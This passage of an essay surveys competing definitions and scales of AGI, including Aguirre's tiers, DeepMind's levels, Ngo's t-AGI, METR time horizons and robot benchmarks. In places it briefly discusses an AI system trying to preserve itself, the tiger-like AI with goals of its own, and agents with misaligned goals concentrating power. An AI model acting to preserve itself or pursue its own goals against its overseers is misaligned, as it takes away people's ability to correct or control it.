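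An AI chief executive would meet most of these conditions and a translation service very few, although both might use the same underlying model. A system's generality is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will try to preserve itself. Predicting this also requires knowing its goals, how far into the future they extend, and how it chooses its actions.

### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, accepts that AGI includes agency but separates it from the other ingredients. The *Executive summary* of his essay Keep the Future Human describes AGI as a combination of three properties whose initials spell the term: autonomy (acting independently), generality (a broad range of tasks and the ability to adapt) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He thinks this combination makes people so effective and would allow machines to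 replace them.

Aguirre also distinguishes autonomy, the ability to act towards goals, from what Keep the Future Human calls sovereignty, which means having goals of one's own. He thinks the two tend to go together, but only autonomy is one of his three properties, which also don't include self-preservation or consciousness.

The Future of Life Institute has turned the three properties into a proposal for regulation. A regulator would count how many of them a system has to a high degree, and the requirements would become stricter as the number rose:

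| Tier | Strong properties | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Two | Registration | Official approval of an assessment that puts the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | All three | Official approval of a safety plan | Formal proof that the system meets requirements such as a kill switch nobody can remove |

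A fourth tier depends only on computing power. The proposal would ban any system that used more than 10²⁷ calculations in training or 10²⁰ per second in operation, until countries agreed to lift the limit.

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. It has strong generality if it can do many things that its developers did not specifically train it to do, and can learn new tasks well. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range. Here is how three systems come out:

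| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
| o3, OpenAI's reasoning model | Weak | Strong | Strong | 2 |
| A self-driving car that drives as well as an expert | Strong | Weak | Strong | 2 |

The Future of Life Institute put AlphaFold in Tier 1 and o3 in Tier 2. It lists self-driving cars as autonomous but not general, without assigning them a tier. A car that drove worse than an expert would be in Tier 1, so improving its driving to expert level would bring stricter rules, even though it would probably make the car safer.

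That result comes from counting properties without considering what the system is for. GPT-3, an early language model that could attempt many tasks but did them unreliably, is in Tier 1 along with AlphaFold, though the two have little in common. Aguirre recognises the problem and suggests that an AI with expert knowledge of viruses should probably go in a higher tier, even if it is narrow and never acts on its own. Counting strong properties gives a reasonable first estimate of how hard a system will be to control, but it is a worse guide to how much harm somebody could do with the system.

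Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm caused by systems that combine all three properties, so an injured person would not have to prove that the developer had been careless. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it was reliably safe and controllable. Companies would then have a financial reason to leave out at least one property.

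They could still build systems with only one of the properties. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* gives as examples a bidding program for auctions, a small language model and the Go program AlphaGo. It also describes combining many limited components into a system that is highly general and capable as a whole but stays under human control, an idea Aguirre traces partly to Drexler.

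Autonomy is the hardest of the three properties to define. The Future of Life Institute's test concerns what a system is able to do without oversight, while Aguirre's also covers a system that somebody could "easily" make autonomous. His version is better for regulation, because otherwise a company could put Heron in a lower tier by adding an approval button and removing it after the inspection. But it would move many general models from Tier 2 to Tier 3, since a short program that feeds a model's answers back to it and lets it use other software may be enough to make it autonomous. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a highly general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If he is right, the boundary between his second and third tiers will depend less on how developers design a model than on how hard it is for other people to turn it into an agent.

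## Google DeepMind's levels and other graded scales

Aguirre's tiers treat each property as either strong or weak, but other researchers grade the properties on a scale. The best-known scale comes from *Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023). They took the idea from the levels of driving automation, which let people discuss policy for self-driving cars without agreeing on when a car counts as self-driving.

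### Six principles

Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions and tests, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them:

1. **Capabilities, not processes.** What matters is what a system can do, so it need not be conscious or work like a brain.
2. **Generality and performance.** A model that attempts every kind of task but often gets them wrong does not qualify on breadth alone.
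3. **Mental tasks, not physical ones.** A body makes a system more general but is not a requirement. Metacognitive abilities are, and for Morris and colleagues these include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
4. **Potential, not deployment.** A system that could replace office workers would count even if the law stopped anyone from using it.
5. **Realistic tests.** The tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even if they are harder to score than the usual benchmarks.
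6. **A path, not an endpoint.** A definition should mark stages along the way.

### Performance and generality

The second and sixth principles produce a table with six levels of performance and two columns, one for narrow systems and one for general systems. Here it is with one of their examples in each cell:

| Level | Performance | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
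| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator | None in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None in 2023; this would be superintelligence |

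Deep Blue is at level 4, although it beat the world chess champion. The modern chess program Stockfish is at level 5. AlphaFold is also at level 5, because it predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists can. DALL-E 2 could draw better than most people, but it fell short of level 4 because it produced hands with the wrong number of fingers. Morris and colleagues added that it might be only Competent in practice, because most users found it hard to write prompts that produced its best images.

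A general system's level is the one it reaches on most mental tasks, though it may do better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming but Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 as "Emerging AGI". That rating is out of date, since it applies to models that are three years old.

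Several definitions of AGI fit on the scale at different levels. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, were describing Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI (level 2) best matched most older definitions, including Legg's, and that reaching it might bring rapid social change. They matched OpenAI's charter with Exceptional AGI, but this is debatable because a level 2 system that did slightly better than the median worker in most jobs could arguably satisfy the charter.

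### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy by how a person and a system divide the work:

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | General AI that would probably make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None needed |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts | Grammar checker | None needed; a Competent narrow system is enough |
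| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when asked | Summarising documents | Emerging |
| 3: Collaborator | The two work as equals | Training against a chess program that explains its play | Competent |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does sub-tasks | AI-led scientific discovery | Expert |
| 5: Agent | The AI works alone | Autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional or superintelligent |

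Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose which level to use. For example, a driving examiner will want a learner to take the test without automation, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere. The risks also vary by level. Morris and colleagues associate AI consultants with misplaced trust, AI experts with mass job losses, and AI agents with misaligned goals and concentrated power.

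Morris and colleagues' forecast for agents looks too cautious if it concerns what companies would release. In 2023 they listed autonomous assistants as not yet possible. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) described Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model well short of Exceptional AGI, as able to carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. But Morris and colleagues also assumed that a level 5 agent would behave as people wanted without constant oversight and would know when to consult them, and companies can sell agents before anyone has achieved that.

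### What the levels leave open

The percentiles depend on the reference group. Above the Emerging level, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, this means adults who are literate and fluent in it. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 adults can read music, and a system sight-reads better than 50 of those 100. It is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults but the 95th percentile of all adults. Morris and colleagues seem to have mixed up the two groups when they rated DALL-E 2 as Expert for drawing better than "most people", since their scale compares systems with people who can draw.

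Comparing a system with skilled people also makes "Competent" a much higher standard than it sounds. If the tasks include specialist work, a Competent AGI must match the median radiologist at reading scans, the median translator at translating, and so on across every field, which no person can do. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that phrases like "better than the average human" leave out the conditions of the comparison, such as how much effort each side may put in.

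The scale also doesn't list the tasks or define what share of them counts as "most". Morris and colleagues expected the share to be very high but below 100%, because people also fail at some things. Heron, the hypothetical system from the first section, beats a typical professional on 450 of 1,000 tasks. If "most" means more than half, Heron is 51 tasks short of Competent AGI, but if it means 90%, Heron is 450 tasks short. Even if Heron closed the gap, it might not qualify, because it keeps nothing it learns from one job to the next.

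Morris and colleagues proposed no test suite because they thought choosing the tasks would need people from many fields and organisations. They wanted a "living benchmark" that testers would keep adding tasks to. A tester could disprove a claimed level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. If a system kept passing most of the tasks, including the new ones, people could accept its level for practical purposes. They acknowledged that every placement in the table is an estimate until such a benchmark exists. Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework is a start on this work.

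Google DeepMind's scale classes systems as either narrow or general, with no levels in between, even though a program that plays one game is narrower than a car that can handle a whole city's traffic.

### Grades of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as a matter of degree. They propose five grades above zero and apply them to four systems:

| Grade | What the system can do | Example |
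|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A family of similar tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several kinds of task that use different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | The majority of human mental tasks | None of the four |
| G.5 | Every human mental task | None of the four |

This fixes the problem with the narrow column, since AlphaGo and Waymo's car now have different grades. It is less useful for chatbots, because ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a grade even though Claude could operate a web browser and complete longer tasks. The step from "several" kinds of task to "the majority" is so large that years of progress could happen within G.3.

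The grades also depend on an unstated level of performance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe G.3 as "mastery" of several domains, yet they note that people had to check ChatGPT-3.5's facts. If Heron's 1,000 tasks were a fair sample of all mental work, Heron would be G.4 compared with the median adult (92% of tasks) but only G.3 compared with professionals (45%). The obvious remedy is to combine the two scales by grading generality separately at each level of performance.

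Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy from A.0 to A.5, based on how much a system depends on outside control. Waymo's car gets A.4, higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's A.3, even though the car is the less general system. They also grade how complex a system's goals are and how much it can affect its surroundings. Connecting a model to new tools can change its profile greatly, which is a good reason to rate products as well as the models inside them.

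### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI developed a scale for its own use and showed it to employees in July 2024, as Bloomberg reported at the time. It has five levels:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.
3. Agents, which can spend several days acting on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators, which can help to invent things.
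5. Organisations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI told its staff that it was at the first level and close to the second. The level names are easy to remember, and each describes something customers could recognise. But the scale has no percentiles, tasks or stated success rate, and none of its levels is labelled AGI.

It also combines several properties that Morris and colleagues keep separate. Moving from a chatbot to a reasoner is a gain in performance, while moving from a reasoner to an agent is mostly a gain in autonomy. The order of the levels is also a forecast of which abilities will come first, and systems with uneven abilities need not follow it. AlphaFold helps scientists make discoveries, which seems to fit the fourth level, but it can't hold a conversation. Even if the scale is meant only for general systems, a general model might contribute to an invention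 before anyone could trust it to book a week of travel.

### Richard Ngo's t-AGI

Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) proposed a scale based on time. A system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most mental tasks when the experts have time t to do each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at tasks like recognising objects and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short passage, and a one-hour AGI would have to write short articles and do most individual tasks in office jobs. Ngo's examples for one month include founding a company, supervising a large project and making new scientific discoveries.

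People who say "AGI is here" and people who say "AGI is years away" may therefore disagree only about t. Someone could accept that a system is a one-minute AGI but doubt that it could run a month-long project, because long projects require coherent plans and a memory of what has already gone wrong. Unlike the percentiles in *Levels of AGI*, which compare finished performance, t also measures how long a system can keep up with people.

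Ngo extended the definition to systems that can compete with n experts working together for time t. This would define OpenAI's fifth level more exactly if someone chose values for n and t.

The definition still uses "most" twice, without a list of tasks or a way to weight them. It also works best if AI performs worse relative to people as tasks get longer, which is plausible overall but not for every ability. The best models of 2025 were strong at mathematics but poor at intuitive physics, which people can do in seconds. A system like this might not qualify as a one-second AGI but might qualify for a longer t.

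### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures something close to t. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert takes, not the time the AI takes, which is typically several times shorter on the tasks it can do.

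To find the horizon, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. AI agents get six attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 10-hour tasks, 50% of 40-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 99% only for tasks of about 24 minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

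A success rate of 50% fits Ngo's definition fairly well, though it may look too low to count as matching an expert. If a task takes successful experts 40 hours on average, roughly half of them would still be working when a 40-hour limit ran out. A model that succeeds half the time therefore does about as well as experts with that limit.

The range of tasks is a much bigger difference. Ngo's definition covers most mental work, whereas METR's main suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR has found that horizons in other fields differ in length but grow similarly, and it expects horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a system's horizon is 40 hours in software, one hour in law and ten minutes in video editing, and that these fields make up equal thirds of mental work. Under Ngo's definition, the system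 is roughly a one-hour AGI, because one hour is the longest time at which it keeps up in two of the three fields.

METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and usually an automatic way to check the answer. The human testers know as little about the project as a new employee would, so someone who had worked on the same code for years might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

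The published horizons have grown quickly. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

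In November, METR published results from a larger suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. If that continued, models would reach tasks that take a working year, about 50 times longer, in around 20 months.

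The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as people normally vary, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. METR's averages include only the people who succeeded, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Most of the human times in the November suite are estimates, so its results could be even less certain.

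Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time could stay steady even if models improved much faster in some periods than in others.

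The November suite also included tasks that require judgement, which a t-AGI would have to handle. Models had to design new AI evaluations for METR, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that one model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. The suite has too few of these tasks to show much about how fast models are improving at judgement.

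Horizons on everyday work inside AI companies appear to be far shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task their models can complete 80% of the time. Faisal gives his results as 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, or about nine hours and six hours. Naam made those estimates by converting the models' scores on another index into hours, so they are not direct METR measurements. But one would expect a large gap if models do best on tidy tasks with checkable answers. A one-week horizon on METR's suite is good evidence that a model can do week-long software tasks of that kind, but much weaker evidence that it is a one-week AGI.

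## Low thresholds: general systems and robots below human level

On Google DeepMind's scale, a system is "Emerging AGI" if it does most mental tasks only about as well as an unskilled person. Some researchers would drop the word "Emerging". They argue that the "general" in AGI doesn't require a system to be good at everything, and that AGI therefore arrived years ago.

### The claim that AGI is already here

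The best-known version of this argument is *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), in which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig applied it to ChatGPT and its competitors. They compared these models to the 1945 computer ENIAC. It was slow and unreliable and had little memory, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its operators could program it with loops and conditional instructions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to look back on the models of 2023 in the same way, as the first general ones, even after much better models appeared.

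They thought the models were general in five respects: the topics, tasks, languages and kinds of media they could handle, and their ability to follow instructions for new tasks. The argument depends mostly on the last of these. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could only diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatments, and a program that engineers train for ten tasks can do only those ten. A language model can attempt a new task that a user describes to it. For example, a user could explain that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the same number of letters and ask for some. "Give" and "take" would be a correct answer.

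Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limited their claim to "information tasks" that people can do, that can be posed and answered in words, and that have measurable results. This leaves out physical tasks such as making coffee. It also leaves out a lot of office work, such as managing a team, because the results are hard to measure.

They also described general intelligence as a matter of degree, which makes it harder to say that AGI arrived in a particular year. They pointed out that the way a test is scored can create apparent jumps in ability. If a test contains only five-digit sums and gives no partial credit, small models score zero and larger ones pass, even though arithmetic has been improving gradually. The ability to follow new instructions presumably improved gradually too. The ENIAC comparison is useful for arguing that language models are a different kind of system from MYCIN, but less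 useful for dating AGI.

In September 2026, Agüera y Arcas restated the argument to Musser. He called language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. Predicting the next word of a text takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some patients with brain damage lose it but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models have no such separation, so people can ask them to do an open-ended range of things. That explains why they attempt so many tasks, but it doesn't show that they do them well. GPT-5 wrote fluently but scored zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of long-term memory storage.

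In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded that current language models meet a common definition of AGI, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Their main principle is that nobody should demand more of a machine than of a person. According to Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, they don't require AGI to be perfect, master every field, think like humans or surpass them.

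They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real humans.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, problems at the level of a doctorate in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

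Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers. They did not require the third, which very few people reach. They also argued that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

As Chollet argued about chess, skill at one thing is good evidence of wider ability in a person but not in a machine. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a similar point about professional exams. A person who passes one can usually do much more than answer exam questions, whereas developers may have trained a model for exactly those questions. The expert tier therefore shows that models can do some very hard tasks, but the definition requires them to do almost all tasks.

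The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a more basic objection in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. In principle, a large enough table could list a reply as good as a person's to anything anyone might type, but nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin concluded that how a system produces its answers matters, and that what people know about the system's origins is legitimate evidence.

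Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already answered objections of this type. They wrote that if a system passes a good test, it is unreasonable to also require it to work in a certain way, and that if the test isn't good enough, people should improve it. Under a definition based on capability, it doesn't matter how a system produces its answers, so Maudlin's table would count as AGI.

The practical part of his objection still holds, though. Any real test covers only a sample of tasks, and how a system works affects what one can infer about its performance on the rest.

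Chen and colleagues dismissed the idea that AGI needs a body as a bias towards humans, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could hardly move. Daniel Story replied on Daily Nous that their own definition is about what humans can do, which arguably includes controlling a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) adds that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. Hawking's example shows that someone can be intelligent without being able to do every human task, but a definition that requires "almost all" of those tasks still has to specify which ones it leaves out.

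### What current models lack

A new employee is usually much better at the job after six months, but a language model with fixed weights doesn't improve with experience in the same way. *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, a forum post, lists six problems that researchers must solve before AGI: learning on the job, data efficiency, planning, reliability, generalisation and learning from video. It contends that language models have made no progress on any of them, which is too strong, since METR has found models completing software tasks that take people a week, and this requires some planning and reliability. The point about learning is harder to dismiss. Models can write notes for later use, but reading good notes about a job doesn't necessarily make someone as good at it as doing it for months.

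Critics also object that models need far more data than people do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is as good as one who took a year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi answered on Daily Nous that a child and a language model differ too much for this comparison. She thinks the child recognises a pattern, while the model relies on the sheer amount of data.

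The chess reply works if AGI means having skills, because learning a skill slowly doesn't make the finished skill worse, but it fails if AGI means being able to acquire new skills, as Chollet argues. If both players had to learn a new game, the slow learner might need another ten years.

A third objection is that early users of the term expected AGI to change the world. Gubrud's advanced AGI could replace people in almost any phase of industry or war, which the chatbots of 2023 could not do. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay in a long line of premature announcements. He recalled that Marvin Minsky had apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer.

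Chen and colleagues think economic expectations distort the question, since speed and profit may result from general intelligence but don't define it. An ordinary person has general intelligence but very little effect on the economy. However, a company can run thousands of copies of a model, and thousands of cheap, tireless copies of an ordinary person would have a large effect. If models have only a small effect, they may lack something that ordinary people have, or adoption may just be slow, so economic effects are only indirect evidence of general intelligence.

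### A definition that most people would fail

On AI forums, defenders of a low threshold often point out that most humans would fail the high ones. If AGI has to do everything that any human can do, it must match Einstein at physics and the best people in every other field, which nobody has ever managed. Such a definition sounds like human level but describes many geniuses combined, which makes AGI look far away. They argue that because people are the usual example of general intelligence, a definition that excludes most of them is a bad one.

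The usual reply is that most of what makes humanity powerful, such as inventing new technology, is beyond most individuals. Passing a threshold that the average adult can pass would therefore be weak evidence that a system could bring the dangers and benefits that made people interested in AGI.

The forum argument is right about the word "general", but high thresholds may still be useful. An employer or a government may have good reasons to ask when many copies of one AI design could do the work of a whole economy. That threshold shouldn't be called human-level, though, because no human meets it.

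### Separate names for the lower threshold

If both thresholds are worth having, they need different names. One forum proposal uses three:

| Name | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Baby AGI | Solve new problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average |
| Weak AGI | Reason as well as an average person, though it may lack long-term memory, perception or learning on the job |
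| Strong AGI | Do everything the average person can do on a computer |

Another proposal is to define a "minimum viable AGI", the least capable system that should count as AGI. The ideal test would include as many general systems as possible while excluding narrow ones. The proposal lists several candidate definitions, each with its own label. A "Nano AGI" does better than chance on a multiple-choice test that it didn't train on, a "Truck AGI" drives a truck across America, and a "Hyperhuman AGI" can do anything that any human can do with a computer. With separate labels, people who expect the same systems in the same years would no longer seem to disagree about when AGI will arrive.

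A minimum threshold for general intelligence is hard to set because narrow programs can pass easy tests. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe described a student project, a program of about 960 lines, that scored above the human average on some IQ tests. It recognised a few common types of question and could do nothing else. Conversely, one could reasonably call a dog generally intelligent because it can find its way around a new house and learn from its mistakes, but it would fail every test that uses language.

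Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, accepts that "AGI" can reasonably mean a fairly general AI near human level, including current language models. He wants a new term for a stronger kind of system, one that directs its own learning, can think about any topic, understands its own situation and has its own goals. He argues that the two kinds need different safety work. A system that keeps learning may change its beliefs, and developers would need to know that it would still behave well afterwards.

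Herd compares the difference to that between a bomb and a tiger. A bomb can go off because of a human decision or mistake, while a tiger may work out how to find you. He thinks people who consider AI safe often have a tool in mind, while those who worry are thinking of something more like the tiger.

Herd considered "parahuman AGI", "sapient AI" and "artificial individuals", found faults in all three, and eventually preferred "superhuman entities". A commenter suggested listing a system's features instead, but Herd objected that this defeats the purpose of having a common term. The commenter has a point, because Herd's stronger sense combines several traits that can occur separately. A system could keep learning for years without having any goals of its own, and it isn't obvious whether the new term would apply to it. "Superhuman entities" also brings back a performance level, so it would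 exclude a tiger-like AI that was no cleverer than a person.

### The coffee test and the employment test

A low threshold for robots has to include physical work, which most definitions of AGI now leave out. In Wozniak's coffee test, for example, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. It has to find the coffee, the water and a cup, and work out how to use a coffee maker it may never have seen before, because it can't have one built in.

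Almost any adult could do this, so the test doesn't require expert skill. But it covers only one chore, so a robot trained in thousands of kitchens could pass and still be unable to make a bed. Failing wouldn't prove much about intelligence either, since Stephen Hawking would have failed because of his paralysis.

Nilsson's employment test is much broader. It measures the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably, so a robot that can do only some jobs gets partial credit. Nilsson also requires that the machines be able to learn any job, so a collection of separate machines, each built for one job, would not pass.

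As with OpenAI's charter, the result depends on whether one counts posts or occupations. Suppose that 60 of 100 workers are in five occupations that take a few weeks to learn, such as cashier, and the other 40 are in 35 specialised occupations. Someone who can learn only the five easy occupations could work in 60% of the posts but only 12.5% of the occupations. With a pass mark of half, this person would qualify as generally intelligent only if one counted posts.

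A robot can also be general without being as good as a person at anything. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's results for an earlier model, which it tested on a humanoid robot with two different kinds of hand:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Picking things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Picking things up from a table | 68.4% |
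| Picking things up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Ziplock task | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Dustpan task | 32% |

Most adults would succeed nearly every time. A machine that only screwed in bulbs might beat this robot at that task, but it couldn't use a dustpan. The robot is more general than that machine but performs at a lower level, so "general but below human level" describes it better than either "AGI" or "narrow AI".

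Poor reliability matters more as chores get longer. If each attempt succeeds 68.4% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would pick up all of ten things on a table about 2% of the time with one attempt at each, and about 73% of the time with up to three. A robot that is much worse than a person could therefore still be useful, provided it can retry and its failures don't break anything.

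### Robots in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano, making a chess move, watering plants and loading a dishwasher. A model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

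OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scenes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded in every scene of the piano, abacus and conveyor part-fitting tasks. In every navigation scene, every model walked to its goal without disturbing a package. These four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no robot finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

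This is good evidence of generality because the same model handled music, chess and walking in rooms it hadn't practised in. The notes also gave it a simple way to carry over what it had learned. But the robot was simulated, and its failures were in ordinary housework. One task, pouring water from a kettle through a coffee dripper, was much easier than the coffee test because the robot didn't have to find anything in a stranger's kitchen or work an unfamiliar machine.

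How well a model can control a robot also depends heavily on the software between them. Researchers at Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. As with the harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, whether to credit the result to the model or to the whole system is partly a matter of choice.

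*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Wozniak's conditions. It connected OpenAI's Astra model to a humanoid robot with a memory of its surroundings and a library of ready-made skills, such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. In an unfamiliar kitchen, with no training for that room, the robot gathered up coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view. These demonstrations show that a general model can plan chores in a new room, but two successful requests are too few to establish how often it would succeed. The robot could also use only the skills in its library.

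The most reliable result was a 96% success rate on a factory task. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) called the company's most capable model for controlling robots. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported that a humanoid robot had used it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the right containers, while a second model kept track of the overall job. The company did not disclose how many attempts there were or how long they took.

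It is also unclear whether the 96% success rate applies to single brackets or to whole sets of ten. If it applies to single brackets, the robot would sort a whole set correctly only about 66% of the time. Either way, sorting brackets is one task, and a purpose-built machine might do it equally well.

The better evidence of the model's generality comes from the laboratory, where Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying bows on gift boxes and measuring out liquids. 凤凰网科技 reports that its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. These are relative gains, so a doubled success rate could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. To show that the robot was both general and close to human level, the company would need to publish the actual success rates and those of people doing the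 same tasks.

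## High thresholds: AI that improves or sustains itself

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has mostly stopped using the term AGI, though it still sometimes uses it for a loose bundle of abilities. It forecasts separate milestones instead, most of which concern how far AI can take over the work of building better AI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, also tries to avoid the term. She asks what would happen to an industry, or to the AI systems themselves, if every human disappeared. These thresholds are much higher than those in the previous section, and closer to what first made people care about AGI.

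### Five milestones

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how a leading AI company might automate its own research. AI first takes over the coding. It then takes over what the group calls research taste, which means choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. After that, AI systems improve themselves without human researchers. The group defines five milestones along the way:

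| Milestone | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Can do all of an AI company's coding, replacing its entire coding staff | With its human coders gone, the company progresses as fast as it would with human coders and no AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Can do all of a company's AI research, making its human researchers obsolete | Is an AC, and has research taste as good as that of an all-human staff in which everyone is as skilled as the best researcher |
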